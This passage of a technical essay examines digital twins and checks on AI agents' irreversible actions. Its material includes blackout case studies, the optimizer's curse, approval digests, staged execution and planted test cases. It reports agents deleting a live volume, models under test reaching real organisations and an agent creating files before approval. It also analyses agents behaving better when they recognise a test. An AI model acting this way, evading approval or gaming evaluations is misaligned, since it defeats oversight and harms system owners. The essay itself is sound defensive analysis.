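| 15:09 | An engineer suspects the Stuart–Atlanta line. An operator replies, wrongly, that it is in service. |
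| 15:29 | The operator calls the neighbouring coordinator and learns that the line is out. |
| 15:41 | Contingency analysis works again. FirstEnergy loses its third major line. |
| 16:04 | Both programs are back in automatic operation, about two minutes before the cascade. |

The Stuart–Atlanta line was in another coordinator's area, and its status didn't reach MISO's model automatically. The model had electricity flowing along the line when it carried none, so no solution could fit the readings.

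This was a fairly good way for a twin to fail, because the twin produced no answer instead of a wrong one. Most of the delay after 15:09 came from a person's mistaken belief about the line, which led the engineer to spend about 20 minutes looking for a solution with the wrong line status before a phone call settled the matter.

FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the North American grid reliability council, states that operators received no new alarms after 14:14. More than 90 minutes passed before they began to suspect a fault. A screen without alarms looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the alarm software has failed, and a twin fed from that software would have kept showing a healthy grid.

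The blackout started because FirstEnergy's lines sagged into trees that the company had not cut back far enough, not because of the stale line status. FirstEnergy's staff also didn't know how bad their position was. A working estimator would have given MISO the chance to warn them earlier, but nobody can say whether they would have acted in time.

### Wrong numbers and wrong equations

A twin can have perfect data about the present and still predict badly. Suppose sediment and an old concrete step have reduced the base of the tank from 10 m² to 9 m². The ten-minute filling then raises the level by 2.0 m instead of the predicted 1.8 m, exactly to the rim.

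A wrong equation is harder to find, because it can give the same results as the right one for years. In the twin, the outlet always passes 0.05 m³/s. In reality, water leaves faster when the tank is fuller, because deeper water pushes harder. For a simple outlet at the bottom, the flow is proportional to the square root of the level. Both equations give 0.05 m³/s at 6.0 m, so if the company always keeps the tank near that level, it can't tell from its records which one is right.

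Now the agent proposes to shut the inflow and drain the tank for cleaning. The twin assumes that the 60 m³ of water drains at a constant 0.05 m³/s, so it predicts an empty tank after 20 minutes. The real flow slows as the level drops, so the tank still holds 1.5 m of water at that point and takes 40 minutes in total to empty. If the next step in the plan is to open the access hatch near the floor, doing so after 20 minutes would be dangerous.

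The same mistake is harmless for the ten-minute filling because the real outflow increases as the tank fills, so the level reaches only about 7.6 m. Whether a model is good enough therefore depends on the action. A company that has confirmed a twin's predictions for filling has learned little about how accurately the twin predicts draining.

### What the Iberian inquiry found about models

On 28 April 2025 at 12:33, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a 49-member expert panel that also included regulators. The panel's final report came out on 20 March 2026.

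The collapse began with high voltage. Voltage depends on reactive power, the part of the power that moves back and forth in a grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and the voltage rises if nothing absorbs enough of it. Generators disconnect when the voltage gets too high, and in Spain those disconnections raised the voltage further. The first large loss came at 12:32:57, and the remaining lines to France and Morocco disconnected 24 seconds later.

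A Spanish rule, P.O. 7.4, required certain power plants to absorb reactive power. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, says in *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025) that its calculations for the day of the blackout, as for every other day, assumed that all plants met their obligations, and that these plants didn't. It then simulated the event with and without compliance. The grid collapses in the simulation without compliance. In the other, it loses only the generators that disconnected incorrectly, and Spain stays connected to France.

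ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the briefing on the inquiry's results, doesn't list a modelling error among the causes of the 28 April 2025 blackout. It mentions modelling only in its recommendations on oscillations, the repeated swings in power and voltage that had affected the grid earlier that day. The official summary, ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, likewise attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including gaps in voltage control.

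But the panel found that some plants diverged from the requirement, though it allows that they may have had exemptions. It also found the requirement itself weak. A plant had to match its reference value at least 75 per cent of the time, but the rule didn't specify how it should respond to fast changes, and plants faced no economic consequence for missing the target. A plant could follow the rule all month and still do little during the critical 24 seconds. A planning calculation that assumes such a plant always responds will be too optimistic even when every plant complies.

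The parties disagree about how much the plants' behaviour contributed to the blackout. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the generators, and its simulations come from its own models. EPRI, which did its review under contract to Iberdrola and Endesa, two large electricity companies with power plants in Spain, points out that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled for the day was the lowest of 2025, and that nobody replaced a generator that had become unavailable the night before. In *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), UKERC, a British energy research centre with no such client, says that some of the contracted plants "appear to have underperformed in their duty, perhaps critically so", but that the voltage controls available to the operator were also inadequate.

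The firmest conclusion is that the planning calculations assumed a voltage response that the real grid didn't provide, the same kind of error as the tank's constant outflow. A more realistic calculation might not have prevented the blackout, because the operator would also have had to find more plants to run.

The Spanish government's inquiry also describes a setting that a twin could wrongly treat as fixed. The first large loss of generation happened at a transformer that links a 400 kV line to a 220 kV network. Its owner reported that protective equipment had disconnected the plants because the voltage on the lower side exceeded 242.5 kV. Red Eléctrica had measured about 424 kV on the upper side, which corresponds to only 233 kV on the lower side at the transformer's nominal ratio. But operators can adjust that ratio, and the inquiry suggested that it may have been set for an earlier, lower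 voltage. A rehearsal that used the nominal ratio would have shown the plants staying connected.

The protection may instead have acted too early, since other recordings from the site show no voltage above about 238 kV. The owner couldn't say what the ratio had been at the time. Either way, a simulation that assumed the nominal ratio and the legally required protection settings would have been wrong about one of them. The panel also found that many protection settings in Spain differed from the requirements or didn't suit the needs of the grid.

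Wrong numbers and equations in the twin usually leave a regular pattern of residuals. The error has the same sign whenever someone repeats the action, and it grows with the size of the action. A stale valve position tends to appear as a sudden jump. But the company may have no residuals for the kind of action the agent plans to take, especially if nobody can undo it.

### Parts of the world left out

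A twin includes only what its builders thought relevant. The twin of the acetone plant described earlier couldn't have predicted a walkout by the operators, and nobody would expect it to. The dangerous omissions are things connected to the action that nobody remembered to include.

Small solar installations played this part in Spain. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:55, the operator identified 525 MW of small losses across the country, according to the Spanish government's inquiry. About 317 MW of that came from units below 1 MW, such as solar panels on houses. The official sequence starts two seconds later with the first large disconnection, which was 355 MW, less than the small losses combined.

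When a rooftop panel switches off, the house draws more power from the grid, so the grid operator sees an increase in demand rather than the loss of a generator. The inquiry found a similar episode at 11:00 that morning, when demand seemed to jump by about 1,200 MW without a known cause. It judged this compatible with small generators briefly disconnecting. A model with only large plants and customers could reproduce the jump by raising demand, but it would leave out the small generators. If the voltage then rose further, the real panels would keep switching off while the model's customers used as much power as before. After the blackout, Red Eléctrica recommended better visibility of the electricity system.

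A rehearsal can also miss a danger because nobody asked it to test for one. Before the collapse, the Spanish and French operators responded to the oscillations with measures from an agreed protocol, including reducing exports and changing how a cable link worked. The panel found that these measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, though it stayed within the operating range. A rehearsal that tested only whether the oscillations would die down would have approved every measure. The acceptance test has to cover the dangers an action could create as well as the one it is meant to remove.

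Simulations also commonly leave out the time people need to act. Spain had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power when staff connect them. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of their capacity was in use. The rest was nominally available, but staff had to switch it on by hand and didn't have time. A simulation that let the reactors connect instantly would have shown a rescue that was impossible in practice.

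Omissions can also cause a moderate error at each step that compounds into a large one over a series of steps. In the VERID experiment, where the twin left out the settling of the dye, 68 to 70 per cent carried over at each dilution instead of 50 per cent. After six dilutions, the plan would leave 1.6 per cent of the original concentration, but the real rate would leave about 11 per cent, nearly seven times as much.

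This kind of divergence gives the least warning. A missing part causes no residual until an action or event involves it, so a twin can be accurate for months and then fail on the first unusual request. When a residual does appear, it is often where nothing in the action explains it, like the unexplained demand at 11:00. If staff then adjust an existing number until the model fits again, they may hide the only sign of the missing part.

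### Choosing the best of many plans

Because a rehearsal takes few resources, an agent can test many plans in the twin, rather than a single action, and choose the one with the best prediction. Agents are commonly designed this way. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists running multi-step plans through a model to evaluate them as one option for the planning stage. Choosing the plan with the best prediction introduces a statistical bias that makes that plan look better than it is.

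Suppose an agent rehearses 20 plans for running the water company's pumps, and all 20 would really save the same amount, v.

1. For each plan, the twin shows v plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, so the twin is right on average.
2. The agent picks the plan with the highest prediction. Since v is the same for all of them, that is the plan with the largest error.
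3. The largest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87σ, or about 1.9σ.

If σ is 100 euros a day, the agent will overstate its plan's savings by about 190 euros a day. This happens even when the twin is unbiased and used correctly, because the search had nothing to find except error. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse.

The consequences are worse when the twin enforces a safety limit. Suppose several filling plans would each really bring the tank to 8.1 m, 10 cm over the rim, and the twin's prediction of the level has a standard deviation of 10 cm. If a plan passes the check when the twin predicts less than 8.0 m, about one in six of these plans will pass by chance.

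| Plans rehearsed | Average overestimate for the best-looking plan | Chance that at least one overflowing plan passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 4 | 1.03σ | 50% |
| 20 | 1.87σ | 97% |
| 100 | 2.51σ | over 99.9% |

A check that misses a bad plan 16 per cent of the time is almost useless against an agent that can try 20 plans, whether the agent searches through them itself or resubmits after each rejection.

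In practice, plans may share part of their error, and that part doesn't affect how the twin ranks them. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the overestimate from choosing the highest-ranked plan shrinks to 1.87σ × √(1 − ρ), or 1.32σ at a correlation of 0.5. The shared error remains, so with the outlet half closed, every filling plan still looks safer than it is.

Searching is still worthwhile if the plans also differ in real quality. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, the best-looking of 20 plans is better than the average plan by about 1.32σ, and the twin overestimates it by the same amount. The company therefore gets only half the improvement the twin predicted. That shortfall may be acceptable for a pumping schedule, but not for a limit on the level of a tank.

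The effect is stronger when the twin predicts some actions less accurately than others, as is usually the case with unusual actions. Suppose all 20 plans are equally good, but the twin's error is 0.1 units for ten routine plans and 0.5 for ten unusual ones. The plan with the highest prediction will then be an unusual one about 99 times in 100. A search for the highest prediction therefore tends to select the kinds of action on which people have tested the twin least.

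Learned simulators, such as language models that predict the next web page, are particularly prone to this problem. They rely on patterns in past data, so their errors are likely to be largest where the data are sparse. Qi and colleagues describe a related risk: agents trained only on recorded data may behave unpredictably if the real environment differs even slightly from what the data cover. Errors can also grow along a plan. In the 2025 heater study, a language model overestimated temperatures by a growing margin. An agent using those forecasts to find the cheapest way to warm something would favour longer plans, because the forecasts overstate how much those plans would heat it.

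*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of such stand-ins for the real environment, recommends them partly because web agents may submit, delete or send something by mistake and can't take it back. It also warns that stand-ins become less useful as they drift from real evidence, and that "confidently wrong ones can be worse than none". The risk is greater when an agent searches many predictions and picks the highest, because it will tend to pick confident errors.

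This effect appears in the residuals of chosen plans. If the twin is unbiased, the residuals of randomly picked plans scatter evenly around zero, while plans picked for their high predictions mostly do worse than predicted. A company that sees only the plans picked for their high predictions may conclude that its twin has become too optimistic and recalibrate a model that was correct on average. Another sign of the effect is a plan whose good result disappears after a slight change, such as opening a valve ten seconds later.

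### Taking the real system for the copy

In the cases so far, the rehearsal gave a wrong prediction, and the harm came when someone acted on it. If the supposed copy is the real system, the rehearsal itself does the harm. In the PocketOS deletion, for example, the agent mistook a live volume for part of the staging copy.

Anthropic disclosed mistakes of this kind in July 2026, followed by Meta in August and Google in September. In each case, a misconfigured test environment let models under test reach real organisations. The tests were supposed to be contained, so nobody had added the usual checks for live systems.

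What a model believes about its target matters when designing these checks. People who test a model's hacking skills give it practice machines and permission to break into them. If a route leads out of the test, the model can mistake a real organisation's machine for another exercise. Given that belief, it is following its instructions correctly, and a stronger instruction never to harm real organisations won't stop it, because it doesn't think the instruction applies. If the model has good evidence that the target is real and continues anyway, both the model and the environment are at fault.

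The record from before the action is the best evidence for deciding between these cases. It includes what the testers told the model about its surroundings, what the model had seen of the target, and what it wrote about the target at the time. The model's later explanation is weak evidence, for the same reason as at PocketOS.

Making copies more realistic increases the risk of confusing them with the live system. An accurate staging copy has the same file names, customers and tools. These similarities make its predictions useful, but they also remove the clues an agent or a tired engineer could use to tell the two systems apart.

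A careful observer may still find signs that suggest the system is live. A copy should contain only what somebody put there, so new customer records shouldn't arrive by themselves, and every address should be on the list of test machines. But a good imitation might include invented customers too, and an agent whose instructions say that everything is simulated can easily explain away each sign.

### Rehearsing an action and rehearsing an agent

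An agent can also recognise that it is in a test, and may then behave differently than it would in real use. This affects what a company can learn from rehearsal, a word people use for two different things.

Rehearsing an action means running one fixed command on the copy, such as the request to drain tank 4. The water flows the same way whether or not the agent knows about the rehearsal. If the company then releases exactly the same command, the rehearsal is evidence of what that command will do, subject to the differences described above.

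Rehearsing an agent means letting it work freely in the copy, perhaps for a hundred runs, and, if it behaves well there, concluding that it will behave well on the live system. This conclusion assumes that the agent acts the same way in both places.

Suppose an agent would take a harmful step in 10 per cent of live runs. In the copy, it recognises the test in 80 per cent of runs and avoids the harmful step, and in the rest it acts as it would live. The testers will see harm in about 2 per cent of runs. They have a 13 per cent chance of seeing no harm in a hundred runs, compared with about one in 40,000 if the agent never recognised the test. More runs in the same copy would give the testers a more precise estimate of the 2 per cent rate but would not reveal the live rate of 10 per cent.

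An agent can behave differently in rehearsal than in reality without planning to deceive anyone. It may have learned to be more careful when a task looks like an examination, or less careful when it believes that nothing is at stake. In the second case, the tests would make it look less careful than it is.

The distinction isn't perfect, because a command can also depend on its surroundings. As an ordinary precaution, a script may skip the deletion on any machine with "test" in its name, so a rehearsal there would show no deletion. But a reviewer can find that condition by reading the script, and no one can yet read a model in the same way. A rehearsal of the exact command is therefore a safer basis for an irreversible action than the agent's good record in a copy.

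## Testing the twin and carrying out the approved action

A company can test a twin on actions whose results it already knows. The test shows how far the twin's predictions usually are from the measured results, and the company can add that distance to each new prediction as a margin. The margin doesn't help much if the real system changes after the rehearsal, for example because somebody closes a valve, so the program that carries out the action also has to compare the real system with the prediction while it runs.

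### What testing a twin involves

The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter of their report on digital twins, divides testing a twin into three tasks. Verification checks whether the program solves the model's equations correctly. Validation measures how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. Uncertainty quantification estimates how wrong the predictions may be and identifies where the uncertainty comes from.

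For the water company's tank, verification means confirming that the program's result for ten minutes of extra inflow, a rise of 1.8 m, matches a calculation by hand. Validation means filling the real tank and finding that the water level rises by about 1.8 m. Uncertainty quantification turns the prediction "7.8 m" into "7.8 m, give or take 0.3 m". The twin that assumed a constant outflow would pass verification but fail validation for draining, because it correctly solves an equation that doesn't describe how the real tank drains.

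The National Academies want every prediction to come with a confidence level, and testing to continue as long as the twin is in use. Staff replace sensors, the plant ages, and engineers update the model, so a test result applies only to one version of the twin and one state of the plant. The National Academies also want users to be told about each update and how it changed the test results. They found no common standards for reporting such results.

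Standards bodies have since published several documents on twins and models, but none of those below sets out how to test a twin. ISO/IEC's *Digital twin* (2025) is a scheme for assessing how advanced a twin is, and ISO/IEC's *Digital twin* (2026) is a reference architecture. *Guide to a Model Life Cycle Approach* (2026), from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), covers verification and validation, but for computational models in general. ISO's *Automation systems and integration — Digital twin framework for manufacturing* (2026) comes closest, because its planned Part 8 would cover all three tasks for digital twins. Part 8 was still a proposal in June 2026 and would apply to manufacturing, so a water company has to set its own test for now.

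### Replaying recorded actions

The simplest test is to repeat old actions in the twin.

1. Choose past actions for which the company recorded the starting state, the exact commands and the measured result. Leave out any that engineers used to adjust the twin, since a model usually fits the data it was adjusted to.
2. Set the twin to the recorded starting state.
3. Run the same commands, without giving the twin any later measurements. A twin that takes in new readings during the replay corrects itself and hides its error.
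4. Subtract the predicted result from the measured one to get the residual.
5. Group the residuals by kind of action, because a twin that is good at filling may be poor at draining.

Suppose the company has records of eight ten-minute fillings. The replays give residuals of +0.20, −0.15, +0.05, −0.20, +0.10, +0.15, −0.10 and −0.05 m. They average zero, so the twin isn't biased, and their standard deviation is about 0.15 m. A filling passes if:

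predicted level + average residual + 2 × standard deviation ≤ limit

For the agent's ten-minute request, this gives 7.8 + 0 + 0.3 = 8.1 m. The rim is at 8.0 m, so the program refuses the request. A nine-minute filling should reach 7.62 m, or 7.92 m with the margin, so it passes. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of an overflow is about one in 11 for the ten-minute filling and about one in 175 for the nine-minute one.

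Two standard deviations is a convention, and there is reason to use more. Eight records give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.30 m. Allowing for this raises the margin from 0.30 to about 0.38 m, which puts the nine-minute filling at the rim.

The margin should also grow with the number of plans the agent may try, because each one is another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a plan would fill the tank exactly to the rim. With a margin of two standard deviations, it passes about 2.3 per cent of the time. If the agent rehearses 20 such plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 37 per cent. With a margin of three standard deviations, that chance is under 3 per cent.

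The bell curve also describes only ordinary errors. The half-closed valve made the twin's prediction wrong by 1.5 m, ten times the standard deviation. A margin large enough to cover that error would leave 0.5 m of the tank's headroom usable, so the company has to detect such faults in time instead.

### The tested range

A margin applies only to conditions like those in the records, so the company should list the residuals with the range of conditions under which it collected them. The program should then compare each proposal with that range.

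| Condition | Eight recorded fillings | Proposed nine-minute filling |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 4.1 to 5.7 m | 6.0 m |
| Highest level | 5.8 to 7.4 m | 7.62 m |
| Inflow | 0.08 m³/s | 0.08 m³/s |
| Outlet | fully open | fully open, according to the controller |

The proposal passes the margin test but is outside the tested range in two rows. Nobody has compared the twin with the real tank above 7.4 m, where the walls might narrow or an old pipe might let water out. Listing conditions one at a time can also hide untested combinations. If all the high fillings took place at night, when the town uses little water, the twin is untested for a high filling by day, even though the records include both that level and that hour.

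The National Academies expect this to happen, because a real system changes over its life and can reach states far from those its engineers first tested. They say predictions outside the tested conditions need research. In the meantime, three responses are sensible.

The program can refuse an untested action. Refusing makes sense when nobody can undo the action and waiting does little harm, as when deleting an archive with a tool the company has never rehearsed using. But if the program refuses every untested action, the range of tested actions never grows.

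One option is to ask a person, which helps when that person knows something the twin doesn't, such as an operator who has watched this tank fill to the rim. The request should state which condition is outside the range and by how much. An operator who sees only "predicted level 7.62 m, limit 8.0 m" is likely to accept the number, for the same reasons people follow a faulty flight computer.

Or it can act in smaller steps, stopping after each to compare the result with the twin's prediction. This works when the first steps would be harmless even if the twin were badly wrong. Each step also adds a record, so the next filling to that level may be inside the tested range.

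### The gap between check and action

Time passes between a check and the action it allows. A program reads the system's state, the twin runs, an operator decides, and then the valve opens. By then, the real system or the proposal may have changed. Security engineers call a failure to account for such changes a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

Suppose the twin rehearses the nine-minute filling from 6.0 m and the operator takes four minutes to approve it. Meanwhile, a worker half closes the outlet. At the usual inflow the level rises by 15 cm a minute, so by the time the approval arrives the filling would start from 6.6 m, 0.6 m higher than in the rehearsal.

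The remedy is to read the state again just before acting. The nine-minute filling has 0.08 m to spare beyond its margin, so the program can go ahead if the level is no higher than 6.08 m. Otherwise it should rehearse again from the new level. An ordinary program should read the level and send the command to the valve in a single operation. If the agent reads the level, reasons about it and then sends the command, the level can change while it reasons. In the heater experiment described earlier, a language model took 34 seconds for one decision.

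*Mind the Gap* (2025) studied this problem in language-model agents. The researchers listed every ordered pair of an agent's tools and had a model label the pairs in which the first tool checks something that the second relies on. When an agent is about to complete such a pair, a monitor stops the call and alerts the user. Alternatively, the system replaces the two tools with a single tool that both checks and acts, which leaves no time for the model to reason in between.

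According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), these two measures and a rewritten prompt together cut the share of runs with such a flaw from 12 to 8 per cent. The benchmark has 66 tasks, so the improvement may amount to only a few runs, and two thirds of the flaws remained. The survey includes only two papers on the subject, and the other one found the same flaw in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites.

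In a browser, the interval can be very short. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines pages that change within a single step, after the agent has picked a target but before its click lands. If a banner loads and pushes the page down, a click meant for "Keep order" may land on "Cancel order". Checking the page again before each click shortens the interval but doesn't remove it. The program could instead confirm, as part of the click, that the button under the pointer is still the one the agent chose.

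### Tying approval to the exact action

The proposal can also change after the check, for example when another program replaces a script that a reviewer has already read. The approval then no longer applies, so the program that carries out the action has to detect the change.

Programs usually check that an action is the approved one by using a digest, a short string calculated from the full contents of a file or command. Changing a single character gives a different digest. The program stores the digest with the approval, recalculates it just before running the action, and stops if the two differ.

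An approval should lock in more than a digest of the command, because the same command can have different effects in different places. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) lists what an approval should lock in for three kinds of high-risk action, and which changes after approval a test should try.

| Action | What the approval fixes | Changes to test for |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | source account, asset, amount, recipient, network | new recipient, changed fee, second use |
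| Infrastructure change | digest of the plan, target resources, environment, intended change | additional targets, live system no longer in the expected state |
| Software release | digest of the program, service, settings, destination | swapped program, expired approval |

The designers have tried out this specification on a small Python model that holds its data in memory. This gives no evidence about how such approvals perform in a busy company.

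*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that also limits each approval to one use. A change to the target, a value or the state voids the approval. EffectMatch marks the approval as used before the first step that has an effect, so the approval stays used even if the program then crashes.

Suppose the water company's program sends a payment of 7,000 euros and crashes before recording it. If the approval were still valid after a restart, the program would pay twice. EffectMatch's one-use rule prevents this, but if the crash came before the payment was sent, the supplier isn't paid until someone investigates and approves the payment again. For payments, a delay is better than paying twice. Repeating an order to close a valve does no harm, so the one-use rule has little purpose for that action.

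In *Reliable Before Profitable*, Mao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without such a check. Their system, QuantHarness, uses AI agents to turn a written request into a trading strategy. A reviewing stage called the Judge examines each candidate strategy, and after approval the system "freezes" it as the accepted version. The researchers picked 14 of 30 tasks without looking at the tasks' content or results. On those 14, they swapped the candidate between approval and freezing, and they left the other 16 alone.

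The system caught all 14 swaps when it checked that the frozen candidate was the approved one. Without that check, all 14 swapped strategies became the accepted version. The 16 controls had the same results with or without the check.

The result is clear but nearly guaranteed, because two identities either match or don't. The researchers planted the swaps, so the test can't show how often a candidate changes by accident in real use. It does show that no other part of this system detected the swaps. The approval stayed on record, and the run continued normally with a strategy the Judge had never reviewed.

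In a related test from the same study, the agent could avoid a delay by requesting a step that created files before approval came. It did so in 22 of 30 cases. A check on each tool call blocked all 22 requests, and when the researchers removed that check, all 22 created files. Both tests used a single model, GPT-5.5, to generate the strategies. Still, the 22 cases are a reason to put the approval check in the program that carries out the action, since an instruction to wait works only if the agent follows it.

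### Carrying out the action in steps

A state check just before the action can't detect a valve that somebody closes a minute later. To detect that, the program has to use staged execution, which means dividing the action into steps, predicting the result of each, and comparing the prediction with the actual result before going on.

For the tank, a first step of two minutes should raise the level by 0.03 × 120 ÷ 10 = 0.36 m. If the outlet is half closed, the level rises by 0.055 × 120 ÷ 10 = 0.66 m. The tolerance can come from the same residuals as the margin. If the twin's error grows in proportion to time, its standard deviation over two minutes is 0.03 m, so a tolerance of two standard deviations is 0.06 m. The 0.30 m difference between the two rises is five times the tolerance, so the program stops the filling at 6.66 m and prevents an overflow.

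When the program stops an action, it has to put the system in a safe state. If it only returns the inflow to its usual 0.05 m³/s, the level keeps rising and the tank overflows about nine minutes later, because the half-closed outlet passes only half that much. The program should shut the inflow, so the level falls by 15 cm a minute while staff look for the cause. The company has to choose the safe state for each action in advance, and it should be safe even if the twin is wrong.

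The length of a step depends on the worst fault the company wants to survive. If the outlet closes completely while the inflow stays at 0.08 m³/s, the level rises by 0.48 m a minute. The table gives the time left before an overflow if this happens at different stages of filling.

| Minutes of filling done | Predicted level | Time to overflow if the outlet closes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 m | 4.2 minutes |
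| 2 | 6.36 m | 3.4 minutes |
| 4 | 6.72 m | 2.7 minutes |
| 6 | 7.08 m | 1.9 minutes |
| 8 | 7.44 m | 1.2 minutes |

Two-minute steps are safe for the first six minutes but too long after that. Three two-minute steps followed by three one-minute steps would complete the nine-minute filling and reveal even a blocked outlet before the water reached the rim.

The program should also compare the running total with the original prediction. If the outlet passes 7 per cent less than in the twin, the level rises by 0.40 m in each two-minute step instead of 0.36 m, a difference within the tolerance. After nine minutes the level is 7.81 m, 0.19 m above the prediction. The 0.30 m margin covers this error, but a program that restarts its prediction from the measured level after every step would never report it.

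Software teams do something similar in a canary release, where a few customers get the new version first. The agent that is about to email 3,000 customers can send 30 emails and wait an hour for complaints. Those 30 emails can't be unsent, but the damage is a hundredth of what it could have been. A company can also make a small first payment to a new account to confirm that it reaches the right payee.

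Some actions can't usefully be carried out in stages. A circuit breaker can't be partly opened, and a single call deleted the PocketOS volume. For these actions, safety depends entirely on the checks beforehand and on any delay before the effect becomes permanent.

### D-World: revising the twin after each step

When a step goes wrong, the company also has to decide what to correct in the twin. *D-World* (Wen and Wang, 2026) describes a two-armed robot at the robotics company Geek+ that goes through a cycle of prediction, action and correction for each short movement.

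1. An AI agent called Sense looks through the robot's cameras and writes a twin of the scene as a program that a simulator can run.
2. Another agent, Plan, tries out movements in the twin and proposes a chunk, a sequence lasting up to about a minute. It also states what it expects the chunk to achieve.
3. An ordinary program simulates the chunk in the twin from the robot's measured position. It refuses the chunk if the movement exceeds the robot's limits or the expected result doesn't occur.
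4. The robot moves. The program compares the position of each hand with the prediction, records an alert at a deviation of 3 cm and stops the motion at 10 cm.
5. Plan explains any remaining difference by correcting where objects are or by proposing a new value for something like thickness or friction. The program replays the latest chunk with the new value, and accepts it only if no residual gets worse by more than its tolerance. (For the position of the robot's hand, the tolerance is 6.6 mm.)

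If no new value explains the difference, Sense rebuilds the scene. A chunk that Plan prepared in advance may follow without new planning only if the measurements after the previous chunk agreed with the prediction.

In one run, the robot tried to lift a slice of bread from a rack. The bread rose in the twin, but the real slice didn't move. Plan reduced the bread's thickness in the twin from 20 to 12 mm, and the replay then showed the gripper slipping as the real one had. The mismatch in the depth images fell from 201 to 11 mm. An earlier guess at the thickness had made a residual worse, and the program had rejected it. In another case, raising a support inside the toaster by 2 cm in the twin reduced the bread's depth residual from 22.4 to 1.5 mm. At a distance of half a metre, the program treats depth differences below 10 mm as noise, so a residual of 1.5 mm is effectively no mismatch.

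A wrong explanation can pass a replay of only the latest step. In the water tank example, the water rose 0.66 m in two minutes, and two revisions fit that measurement. Either the outlet passes 0.025 m³/s instead of 0.05, or the base of the tank is 5.5 m² instead of 10 m². Both would pass a replay of that step alone. Replaying the eight earlier fillings would rule out the smaller base, because the water rose in all of them at about the rate that a 10 m² base predicts. D-World reports a revision's effects on earlier chunks to Plan, but those effects don't block the revision.

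Wen and Wang also prove a rule for choosing the next measurement. If two candidate versions of the twin predict results that differ by more than twice the measuring tolerance, the measurement must rule out at least one of them. With the inflow shut for a minute, the tank would fall by 0.15 m if the outlet is half closed and by 0.55 m if the base is small. The difference of 0.40 m is more than twice the 0.06 m tolerance, so watching the tank for one minute is enough to rule out at least one of these explanations. The inflow is shut in the safe state anyway.

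They then ask when a cautious trial is worth the delay. Suppose an action succeeds with probability q and a failure costs C minutes of recovery, while a trial costs P minutes and removes the risk. Going ahead at once costs (1 − q) × C on average, so the trial is better when:

q < 1 − P ÷ C

If a failure wastes 60 minutes and a trial takes 5, the trial saves time on average whenever the action's chance of success is below 92 per cent. If Sense must rebuild the whole scene afterwards, the trial takes 25 minutes and the threshold falls to 58 per cent. The formula optimistically assumes that the trial can't fail and that the action always succeeds after it. For an irreversible action C is very large, so the threshold is close to 100 per cent and a harmless trial is almost always worth making.

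D-World's checks are only partly independent. The program in step 3 is separate from the agents, but Plan writes the expectations that the program tests. If Plan misses a danger, such as a cup behind the toaster, no expectation covers it. The program also tests each chunk in only one version of the twin, and it doesn't limit contact force.

The evidence comes from one robot doing two tasks, handling a towel and putting bread in a toaster. Wen and Wang acknowledge that they haven't systematically compared their method with others, and they don't report how many harmful chunks the checks stopped. The cycle is also slow. In the towel task, the robot moved for seconds at a time while the models computed for most of an hour, and one reconstruction of the scene took about 20 minutes. That delay may be acceptable before an irreversible action, but not if conditions keep changing in the meantime,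 as when a tank is filling.

### Railway's deletion delay

A system can delete data by hiding it, waiting, and then erasing it. Railway now does this for all volume deletions, with a 48-hour wait. Abdelwahab summarised the aim as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Railway made the change so that a runaway script or an overeager agent could not wipe out data with a single request, according to its changelog entry of 1 May (Railway, 2026).

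Before the change, the protection against accidental deletion through the API was a one-sentence warning in the documentation, which a Railway employee quoted to antjanlaban. Such a warning can't stop a request from an agent that hasn't read it.

During the 48 hours, the company can make the comparison that staged execution requires. While the volume is hidden, any program that still needs it fails, which shows that the deletion was wrong before it becomes permanent. At PocketOS, the missing bookings were discovered the next morning, which would have been within the 48 hours.

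The delay has also confused at least one user. In the forum thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported that Railway's tools showed the deletion as successful but the volume stayed on the list. The user thought the deletion had failed and kept repeating the command. Railway replied that it had worked and that a volume holding data stays visible until the 48 hours are over.

An agent could make the same mistake, and it might go from repeating the command to looking for a stronger one. For a soft deletion, it should therefore predict that the volume will still be listed with an erasure date. If the program compares the result with "the volume is gone", it will report a residual every time the safeguard works.

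## Measuring whether the checks work

Suppose the water company checks every irreversible action its agent proposes, and a year passes without an accident. If the agent proposes 8 such actions a month, or 96 a year, and one in a hundred is harmful, the company would often go a year without an accident even with a poor check or no check.

| Check | Chance of a year without an accident |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
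| Misses 86.4%, like the testers who approved commands | 43% |
| Misses 17%, like the classifier in March 2026 | 85% |

A year with no harmful actions is only about twice as likely with the good check as with the poor one, because the agent makes fewer than one harmful proposal a year on average. To learn more, the company has to give the check harmful-looking proposals and count how many it stops.

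Collections of accidents can't replace this test. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 events involving AI agents in *The Agent Incident Registry*, and they say the catalogue can't be used to estimate failure rates or how well controls work. It doesn't count the actions that went well. A list of successes is incomplete too. Anthropic describes three harmful actions that auto mode stopped inside the company, including an attempt to kill processes across about two thousand groups of running programs. The classifier can evidently catch such actions, but these examples don't show how many it missed.

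### Planting test cases

A planted test case is a proposal that looks harmful to the checker but can't cause harm. Airports do this when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. In its experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic changed only the text on the screen. A classifier judges the command itself, so the company can aim a real command at a decoy, such as a storage volume full of made-up pressure readings.

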